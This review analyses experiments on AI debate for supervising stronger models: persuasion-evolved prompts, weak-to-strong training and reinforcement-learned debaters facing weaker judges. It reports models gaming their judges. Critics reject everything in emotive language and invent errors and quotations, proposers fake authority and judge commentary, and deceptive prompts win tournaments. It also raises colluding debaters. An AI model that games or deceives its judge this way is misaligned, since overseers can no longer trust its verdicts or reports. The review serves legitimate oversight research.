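Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left the debaters' weights alone and changed only the prompt that told them how to argue. They used the hidden-text task with hard QuALITY questions. Qwen2.5, an open model, acted as both debater and judge, and the group repeated the experiment with versions of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The evolutionary loop goes as follows:

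1. The program starts with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families such as rationality, authority and deception. Some are crude, for example "You use statistics to win debates", "You're god" and "You lie".
2. The prompts compete in a tournament. In every match, each prompt argues for both answers and speaks both first and second. The prompt to which the judge gives more probability overall wins.
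3. The program calculates Elo ratings from the results and removes the lower-rated half of each family.
4. A language model reads the survivors and writes new prompts in the same style to fill the gaps.
5. After 20 generations, the group tests the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions.

This version needs no answer-key labels for its rewards, because the judge's preference decides every match. The other version rewards correctness, so it needs one answer-key label for every training question. It rates prompts in pairs. The two prompts still defend opposite answers, but both win when the judge picks the correct one. Each question has its own difficulty rating, which replaces the opponent's rating in the Elo formula.

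Besides the objective, this changes what evolves, from single prompts to pairs, and the instructions given to the model that writes new prompts. Reedi and colleagues present the objective as the only change.

Selection did produce better debaters. The evolved prompts were rated 132 Elo points higher on average than an equal number of control prompts generated without selection, which corresponds to winning about 68% of debates against the controls.

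### Elo and judge accuracy

With the 7B model and ten questions, prompts with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on the test questions (r = 0.892). This agrees with what Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues found in the same kind of task, but it is weak support because the correlation comes from one of twelve conditions, with only ten test questions. It also includes a family called "inept persuasion", in which the program deliberately kept the worst prompts. Part of the correlation may therefore arise only because incoherent arguments don't inform a judge.

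With the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality was the strongest family for most of the run, but deception overtook it in the last two generations, which gives some reason for concern. In the examples Reedi and colleagues published, the deception prompts evolved from "You lie" and similar instructions into long directions to claim unmatched expertise and overwhelming support. The instructions to the debaters and judge don't mention verified quotations, so the judge had little protection against invented evidence. The group advises against optimising for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deception.

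### The gap between training and test accuracy

The group's main result is about overfitting, which they measured as accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on the test questions. The table shows this gap in percentage points for prompts evolved to win and for prompts evolved to be correct.

| Questions in each set | 7B, win | 7B, correct | 32B, win | 32B, correct | 72B, win | 72B, correct |
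|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Reedi and colleagues count a lower gap as better, even when it is negative. By that rule, evolving prompts to win did better than evolving them for correctness in ten of the twelve conditions. The largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from the 7B model with three questions. With 100 questions, evolving prompts to win did better by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 for the 72B model, but evolving them for correctness did better by 1.6 points for the 32B model.

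*Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiment, reports statistically significant advantages for persuasion in eight of the twelve conditions. But the confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 best prompts, not the questions, so they don't account for which three questions happened to be drawn, which is probably the largest source of error.

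The measure also favors prompts evolved to win. The model that writes new prompts is given earlier prompts but not the questions, so the prompts can't contain memorised answers. They overfit because the program selects the ones that happened to do well on the training questions. Suppose 35 candidates would each lead the judge to the correct answer 60% of the time. On three questions, seven or eight would get a perfect score by chance. If the program keeps those, training accuracy is close to 100% but test accuracy is 60%.

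Prompts evolved to win are not selected for training accuracy, so this kind of luck inflates their training accuracy much less. Choosing prompts at random would also give a gap of about zero, without improving anything.

Test accuracy is therefore the more useful comparison. Reedi and colleagues report that training for correctness often gave higher accuracy on the training questions, while training to win frequently matched or beat it on the test questions. They plot these accuracies but don't give the numbers. If the result is right, a judge's verdicts were about as useful for training as a handful of correct answers. That would be encouraging for tasks with no answer key, but it doesn't show how verdicts compare with thousands of correct answers.

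The two sets of gaps also may not measure the same thing. The thesis defines the gap as a difference in accuracy, but describes the final evaluation as producing win rates for persuasion and accuracy scores for correctness. If the comparison used win rates, a small gap would mean little, because a prompt's opponents face the same new questions, which are just as hard for them.

The group varied the number of labels from 3 to 100, but the test set grew along with the training set. They also chose questions starting with the shortest stories, so the larger sets included longer stories. The paper doesn't print the accuracies, so the experiment gives no curve of accuracy against labels.

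### What a prompt can't learn

Changing a prompt, like best-of-N sampling, can only draw on skills the model already has, and here one instruction of at most about 200 words had to work on every question. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it can teach new skills, but it can also make the model memorise its training answers. The overfitting that Reedi and colleagues measured came from selection, so it may be weak evidence about overfitting in reinforcement learning.

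In their 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between training and validation rewards when the rewards came from a judge model than when they came from an answer key. Despite the larger gap, the model trained on the answer key was more accurate on the validation problems.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Lang and colleagues combined debate with correct answers rather than comparing the two. Their experiment builds on weak-to-strong generalisation, the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves, with the weak model standing in for the people.

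The strong model could learn to copy the mistakes in the weak model's labels. But if it learned the task well in its earlier training, the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. It can then answer correctly in some cases where the weak model was wrong.

Researchers measure this by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

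Here "weak" is the accuracy of the weak model, "weak-to-strong" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model trained on weak labels did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the strong model trained on correct answers.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiment may be easier than supervising a model with abilities beyond any person's, because GPT-4 had already read a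 great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, and the more capable model would have had no such examples.

### Debate transcripts as extra input

Lang and colleagues tried to improve the weak supervisor before it labelled anything. They used Qwen-7B as the weak model and Qwen-14B as the strong one:

1. Two copies of the strong model debate whether a proposed answer is correct, over three turns.
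2. The weak model reads the question, the answer and the debate, and trains on the correct label.
3. The group repeats this with new debates until it has four weak models, each trained on a different set of transcripts.
4. The four weak models label a second set of examples, and the program averages their probabilities.
5. The strong model trains on these averages.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already described a similar method, in which a weak model read debates about science questions and labelled the answers for a strong one. Lang and colleagues went further by training the weak model on the transcripts.

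They tested the method on four datasets: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), common-sense questions about short stories (CosmosQA), and human preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH). The table shows accuracy in percent. The three middle columns are for the strong model trained on weak labels.

| Dataset | Weak model | Labels made without debate | Labels from one weak model with debate | Labels from four weak models with different debates | Strong model trained on correct answers |
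|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Compared with labels made without debate, the full method raised PGR from 44% to 77% on SciQ, from 51% to 69% on BoolQ, from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA and from 35% to 70% on AnthropicHH. These gains amount to only 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy, because the gap between the weak model and the ceiling was only two to four points. The confidence term from Burns and colleagues, and a variant of it, never beat the plain method by more than 0.2 points.

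The AnthropicHH result is uninformative because even the strong model trained on correct answers scored 50.8%, about chance, which left almost nothing to recover.

### Where the improvement came from

A single weak model given debate transcripts gained at most 0.2 points over the plain method. Most of the improvement appeared only with four weak models that were each given different debates. Four models that were given the same debates and differed only in their random training seed did little better than one. Lang and colleagues conclude that the variety of arguments mattered.

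That may be right, but four debates also give the supervisors four times as much text from the strong model. The group didn't test the same amount of text without an opponent. When they replaced debate with consultancy, the strong student did about as well as with no arguments. But each consultancy was a single turn, and the group doesn't report whether the consultancy version also used four weak models. One weak model with debate beat consultancy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

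The group reports a clear jump in accuracy between three and four weak models, and little change with five or six. Averaging normally brings gradual, diminishing gains, so the jump may partly be noise. The tables have no error bars.

The published example also contains little refutation. The debaters argue over whether people use electromagnets to lift scrap iron. The debater with the wrong answer claims that electromagnets only hold and manipulate metal, because their fields are too weak to lift large masses. The other debater replies that this "is not the case" and repeats that electromagnets lift things. This reply gives the weak model no new evidence, though Lang and colleagues call it convincing.

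Debates longer than three turns reduced accuracy, which the group attributes to Qwen-14B's difficulty with long transcripts. The group doesn't report how accurate the weak models became after training on debates, so the strong student's gain is the only sign that its supervisors had improved.

Later work on weak-to-strong generalisation gives another reason for caution about PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four earlier methods by hand on human preference data and recovered at most 23% of the gap. One of the four trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak one, which is close to training one side of a debate. A team of Claude agents then found methods that recovered as much as 97%. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only 0.5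 points, which was within the noise.

### A supervisor that learns and debaters that don't

Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, trained debaters to persuade a fixed judge. Lang and colleagues later reversed this design. They gave the debaters fixed instructions, with no reward for winning, and trained the weak model to use their arguments. At the end they also trained the strong model, but to classify answers rather than to argue.

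The debaters never learn from the supervisor's decisions, so they can't learn to hack the judge. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether competition improves arguments, or whether a supervisor trained on today's debates would still judge well if debaters were trained to beat it.

It also doesn't show how many labels debate could save. The group drew at most 20,000 examples from each dataset and used half of them to train the weak model, so it had at most 10,000 answer-key labels per dataset, and they never varied this number. To measure label efficiency, they would have had to train weak models with and without transcripts on, say, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 correct answers, and check whether those trained with transcripts on fewer answers matched those trained without them on more.

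## Reinforcement learning against a fixed weaker judge, 2026

In 2026, two groups used reinforcement learning to train debaters that wrote their own answers instead of defending assigned ones. In both experiments, one copy of a model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker judge model with fixed weights decided whether the solution was correct. The debaters' rewards came from model verdicts, so no person judged anything during training. The groups used the answer key only to measure the results and to train separate models for comparison.

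The main findings seem to conflict. Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate while judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate training reduced judge hacking.

### Better solutions, worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues took their problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version of the debate, the critic criticizes the proposer's solution once. In the long version, the proposer then replies and the critic speaks again. They also trained one proposer without a critic, a setup they call consultancy, and another with rewards based on the answer key. They expected consultancy to do worst and answer-key training to do best, with debate in between.

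Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs, and both versions of debate ended between the floor and the ceiling. In a second set of runs, Qwen3-30B was also the judge, and the four curves were hard to tell apart. This judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could add little.

In the long debates with the Llama judge, however, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate more than the models, because the critic always gained from a rejection, had no reward for honesty, and spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show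 that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

These results come from a single random seed. The group also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy, which may have widened the gap between the two.

### How a proposer learns from a harsh judge

Proposer accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because the training algorithm compares each solution with others to the same problem. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the program subtracted their average reward from the reward of each. Training makes a solution more probable if its reward is above that average, even if all eight rewards are low.

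Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and the proposer is right in a share $q$ of its attempts. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the average reward is $qa + (1-q)b$. After the program subtracts it, correct and wrong solutions earn on average

$$(1-q)(a-b) \quad\text{and}\quad -q(a-b).$$

Both amounts depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. A critic that makes the judge equally harsh towards all solutions lowers every reward by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged. The following made-up numbers show how misleading judge accuracy can be as a guide to the training signal.

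| Judge | Proposer accuracy | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Reward advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 90% | 40% | 81% | 0.50 |
| Made harsh by a critic | 80% | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Made gullible by a proposer with no critic | 70% | 98% | 96% | 70% | 0.02 |

The harsh judge still favors correct solutions by a wide margin, while the gullible judge's verdicts teach the proposer almost nothing.

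The drawback of a harsh judge is that it may reject all eight solutions to a problem. They then earn the same reward, and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. The harsh judge in the table accepts 25% of solutions overall. If its verdicts were independent, it would reject all eight solutions for about 10% of problems. At an acceptance rate of 5%, that would rise to about 66%.

The averages also don't show whether the judge always accepts one kind of wrong solution. Training favors the individual solutions that earn the most, so solutions of that kind can spread until they dominate, even if the judge catches most other mistakes. This is how a proposer makes the judge in the first row perform like the one in the third.

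### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a debater about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The difference between the two models matters more here than their level, though stronger models have since appeared. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The debater started slightly below that and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

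One training step for the two-turn debate goes as follows:

1. The program draws a problem and decides at random whether to train the solution or the critique.
2. If it chooses the critique, the model first writes one solution, which stays fixed.
3. The model writes several versions of the chosen turn, and the program completes a debate from each.
4. The judge reads each debate and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct.
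5. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better-rewarded versions of the chosen turn more probable.

The same weights serve both roles, with different prompts. If $v_i$ is 1 when vote $i$ goes to the proposer and 0 otherwise, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{proposer}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} v_i, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r_{\text{proposer}}.$$

The rewards add up to 1, apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length. Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy. When the judge is evenly split on a solution, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single vote and about 0.18 for the average of eight.

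### Measuring judge hacking

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts agree with the answer key:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{C\,W\,A\,R}}.$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. In the denominator, $C$ and $W$ are the total numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and $A$ and $R$ are the total numbers of acceptances and rejections. The coefficient is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

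It is also closely connected to the training signal. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of all solutions, the formula is equivalent to

$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{s(1-s)}}.$$

The three judges in the table above have MCCs of 0.53, 0.23 and 0.06. Unlike judge accuracy, the MCC ranks them in order of usefulness to the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues call judge hacking "reward hacking" and define it as a fall in the MCC during training. A fall alone doesn't prove hacking, because the judge's cases get harder when the proposer stops making obvious mistakes. It is stronger evidence if the proposer's reward rises while its accuracy falls.

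When the group trained the proposer without a critic, the usual form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge accepted more solutions, its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily, and proposer accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

### The 45% figure

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
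|---|---|---|
| Judge model, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge model, with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

To express debate's advantage, the group calculated how much of the gap between the single-player baseline and answer-key training it closed:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45.$$

This resembles the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong generalisation, but that measure starts from the weak model's own accuracy. Measured from the 66.7% that the judge model scored on the same problems, the baseline recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%. By that measure, training on the judge's verdicts recovers much of the gap even without a critic.

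The 45% figure is also imprecise. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered only 23%. The ceiling comes from a single run, the baseline from three runs with different random seeds, and debate from four runs that differed in word limit or prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled the solutions from the point in each run with the best validation results. They treated each solution as an independent trial, although solutions to the same hard problem tend to fail together. They acknowledge that this makes their 99.87% probability that debate beat the baseline overconfident. The interval also reflects thousands of solutions but doesn't account for the small number of training runs.

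The difference after the peak is probably more useful. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and developers would use debate where none exists. They would have to choose when to stop training without knowing where the peak is, and a proposer trained without a critic would lose accuracy if they trained it too long.

Debate needed more training to reach that point. The group cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. Sharing weights between the two roles may also let one interfere with the other, but separate weights would double the memory required.

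### What the judge accepted without a critic

The proposer with no critic learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add commentary written as if by the judge or the missing critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one published example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first. The order would then depend only on which of the first seven letters were left, so the proposer's answer was $2^7 = 128$.

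But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it in the middle of the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can come in any of $k+1$ places or be finished already, so the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The judge retraced the proposer's steps, repeated the false assumption and accepted 128.

Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge responded to things other than correctness. Making the proposer divide its solution into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell faster after the peak.

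Other experiments without a critic suggest that the problem is common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models against their own verdicts on school mathematics problems, in a setting that suppressed the models' reasoning. The share of solutions the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. By the end, the judge must have been accepting more than 92% of wrong solutions, even if it passed every correct one. When Zhou required models from three different families to agree, they still accepted 55% of these errors. Discussion among judges may not help either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues describe panels of identical models in which one judge disagreed with the rest. Lone judges who were right switched to the majority's wrong answer more often than lone judges who were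 wrong switched to the majority's right one.

Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the gap between the two is the cause. Wang trained Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, without a critic, against frozen judges. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. The judges' acceptance rate rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four points, and it fell under the weaker judges. With rewards from an answer key instead of a judge, the same training recipe raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points.

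So a proposer can hack a judge that isn't weaker than itself. The judge's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones predicted the extent of hacking better than the gap between judge and proposer did. In one pairing, a 3-billion-parameter judge was six times the size of its 0.5-billion-parameter proposer. In another, a 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of its 1.5-billion-parameter proposer. If the gap determined how fast hacking happened, the smaller judge should have taken at least as long to hack. But its acceptance of wrong answers rose halfway from the starting level to 100% in only about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the larger judge. Wang had only 12 pairings and could not formally separate the two explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about proposers much stronger than their judges, the case that matters most for debate.

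Wang also found that rising accuracy in experiments of this kind may not mean the model has learned more mathematics. A model normally picks its words with some randomness, and training can raise accuracy just by reducing that randomness. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's randomly sampled solutions had become 23 points more accurate. When the model always chose its most probable next word, the gain was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The same check on debate-trained models would show how much of their improvement is new skill.

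### Word limits on the critic

Kenton and colleagues got their main result only after they restricted the critic. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew longer, the judge was too easily swayed by length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy then collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its critique, while the proposer has to write a solution that will hold up against any critique.

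They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones more the further they ran over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The four debate runs behaved similarly enough that they pooled them, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

A short critique can be enough if it concerns a single checkable step. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers and answered about 15.86. The true minimum is $22\sqrt{11} - 57$, or about 15.97. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce the proposer's value, and the judge rejected the solution. A subtle error spread over several steps might need more explanation than the limit allows.

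Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Even their restricted critics used capital letters, bold type and quibbles about the wording of problems. One version of the prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded only for rejections. The researchers can accept a dishonest critic, since they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer. They are more concerned that a limit tight enough to prevent hacking may also exclude good criticism.

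The word limits also make the supervision depend slightly more on the answer key than the reward formula suggests. A developer could notice without an answer key that the critic was winning almost every debate, but would need some problems with known answers, at least while designing the rules, to know that a 100-word limit preserved accuracy.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To test a judge that can't solve the problems itself, the group stopped Flash Lite from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. They compared three versions: no critic, a critic, and a critic followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

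The judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy both held up best with a rebuttal and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the validation accuracy that the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. An extra turn had not helped the normal judge. This supports using longer debates when the judge is weak, though Wells and colleagues had found some of their worst judge hacking in long debates. Speaking order may explain the difference. In the longer Google DeepMind debate, the proposer spoke last and could answer false criticism, while in the long debates Wells and colleagues ran, the critic spoke last.

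Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the proposer made accusations of its own in its rebuttal. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC was lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the level.

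### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Accuracy was much lower at first, but training raised it to roughly the same peak as with the normal prompt, with or without a critic. Judge performance declined less with a critic, as in the main experiment.

With the weakened judge, the group also prompted the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the usual level, but the critic kept making up errors and the judge kept accepting them as real. Wells and colleagues had a similar result, in which the proposer improved although many verdicts were wrong.

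The group argues that the proposer learned to ignore the prompt because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This is reassuring about instructions that conflict with the reward, but less informative about a model that acquired the aim of misleading people during earlier training, a case Kenton and colleagues leave to later work. Debate training also has to start from models that will compete, since two models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, as they note in their post.

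### Whether both players were still improving

In self-play, a steady win rate can mean that neither side is learning or that both are learning equally fast. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, matching proposers and critics from slightly different points in the same training run. If a later proposer does better than an earlier one against the same critic, the proposer has improved.

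By this measure, the critic improved during roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer during roughly the first 40%, which is also when validation accuracy levelled off. The players showed no clear sign of cycling, in which each side keeps adopting a tactic that beats the other's latest one. But they faced only opponents from no more than 5% of the run earlier or later, so the test can't establish that they had reached an equilibrium.

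It also does not explain why debate training stopped improving the model at 74.7%, when the same model reached 77.3% with answer-key rewards.

### Training on fewer problems

Kenton and colleagues varied the amount of data once, by training on a random 20% of the problems. Rewards on the training problems rose sooner than with the full set, the models began hacking the judge sooner, and they did worse on validation problems.

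The damage depended on the source of the reward. Validation reward dropped sharply in training on the answer key, and less in training on the judge's verdicts without a critic. The group doesn't count the smaller drop in favor of model verdicts, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem will often fool it on others, while a mathematical method may help with only a few. A proposer can therefore learn to persuade the judge from a small number of problems and use that skill on all the rest. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could then do widespread harm.

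Collecting more problems may then help delay hacking, and this requires no human verdicts or answer-key labels. But the comparison includes only two problem-set sizes, and the group's account of it covers training without a critic and training on the answer key. It doesn't establish how debate's advantage changes with the number of problems.

### A critic that knows the truth but can't convince the judge

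The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, and the group wanted to know whether the critic could have done better. They kept a set of solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed and trained only the critic, now with answer-key labels. They rewarded one version of the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and another for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict.

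The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The two rewards measure different things, so their curves aren't directly comparable. Still, the critic evidently could learn to recognise many errors, but this wasn't enough to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its first impression. Elasky and colleagues had similarly found that an accurate critic helps little if the judge doesn't check the critic's claims.

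The critic's task was also harder than that of an ordinary debate critic, which only has to argue for rejection, because it had to defend correct solutions too. For a developer with a limited number of answer-key labels, the result suggests using them to improve the judge before using them to make the critic more persuasive.

### Does the critic have to be trained?

Kenton and colleagues also did preliminary runs with critics whose weights never changed, and runs in which the debate could end in a draw. Neither kind of run did better than training with no critic, and some did worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, by contrast, optimising the critic made no detectable difference.

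The two findings may both be right. A fixed critic faces a fairly limited opponent in best-of-N, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the proposer to write solutions whose errors the critic misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have been a good enough critic without optimisation, while the Google DeepMind model still had to learn how to criticise mathematics. The evidence for training the critic is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because Kenton and colleagues describe these runs only briefly and give no accuracies for them.

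### Why the headlines differ

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder part of MATH | Similar to AIME |
| Length limit | 768 tokens for each passage, including private reasoning | 50 to 150 words for each critique; no word limit on private reasoning |
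| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal |
| Main measure of the judge | Judge accuracy and rejection of correct solutions | MCC |
| Debate runs behind the main result | One seed | Four runs |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the problems used. By their account, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions to them, so Wells and colleagues had to hold it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the later rise in accuracy may have come from learning to fit known methods into that limit. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to find mistakes. When a critic can get more reward by finding real mistakes, training gives it less incentive to invent them.

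The Qwen experiment limited its critic to 768 tokens, which is somewhat under 600 words in English. That was several times what the Google DeepMind critic could write for the judge, so the Qwen critic had plenty of room for rhetoric. But the limit left it little room for the private reasoning a critic needs to find an error, whereas the Google DeepMind critic had plenty.

The conclusion can also depend on which error is measured. Wells and colleagues saw hacking as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues compared judges with and without a critic, and the judge without one accepted more and more wrong solutions. Debate could reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong rejections, and the made-up judges above show that this tradeoff can be worthwhile. In the Google DeepMind runs with word limits, the MCC stayed stable, so the critic didn't just replace one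 kind of error with the other.

The two papers' findings agree more than their titles suggest. In both experiments, when the judge was weak, proposers trained with a critic did better than those trained without one but worse than those trained on the answer key. Both groups found that an unrestrained critic learns to exploit the judge. To learn whether the word limits or the harder problems explain the difference in results, someone would have to rerun the Qwen debates with short critiques, unlimited private reasoning, and more than one seed.

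## Did debate need fewer human judgments than direct labelling?

Nobody has shown that debate needed fewer human judgments than direct labelling. Only the New York University training experiment trained its judge on human verdicts, and it used more verdicts than it had training questions. The other groups trained the judge on an answer key or used a general-purpose model without further training.

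### What each experiment used

The last column covers labels that never affected the debate-trained models' rewards.

| Experiment | Human verdicts | Answer-key labels in training | Model verdicts | Answer-key labels for measurement or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | 0 | Up to 1,586, for the judge | One per debate | 500 questions |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 1,611, for the judge | 0 | 20,032 | 433 questions |
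| Reedi and colleagues, prompts evolved to win | 0 | 0 | All tournament debates | 3 to 100 test questions |
| Reedi and colleagues, prompts evolved to be correct | 0 | 3 to 100 | All tournament debates | 3 to 100 test questions |
| Lang and colleagues, per dataset | 0 | Up to 10,000, for the weak models | Up to 40,000, from four weak models | Test questions |
| Wells and colleagues | 0 | 0 | About 51,200 in 100 steps | Held-out problems and a separate answer-key run |
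| Kenton and colleagues | 0 | 0 | Eight per debate | Validation problems, a separate answer-key run and a side experiment on critics |

The zeros leave out some human work. Companies had already trained the general-purpose judge models, usually with a lot of human feedback. Researchers also used answer keys while designing the debates. Before training, Wells and colleagues adjusted the debaters' and judge's prompts until the proposer's reward tracked its accuracy, which they could check only with known answers. A developer without an answer key would have to adjust the prompts by eye or pay for some labels.

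### Twelve model verdicts for each human one

At New York University, the program built debates for both sides of 1,252 questions. Each side gave four transcripts, and the group did this in two iterations:

$$1{,}252 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 = 20{,}032.$$

The judge model was trained on 1,611 human verdicts. Answering all 1,252 questions directly would have taken 22% fewer human judgments. Each human verdict supported about 12 model verdicts, but this did not save human judgments because the judge gave 16 verdicts on each question.

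(This assumes that both iterations used the same questions. With new questions in the second, direct labelling would have needed 2,504 answers. But the training portion of QuALITY has only about 1,250 hard questions, so the group almost certainly reused them.)

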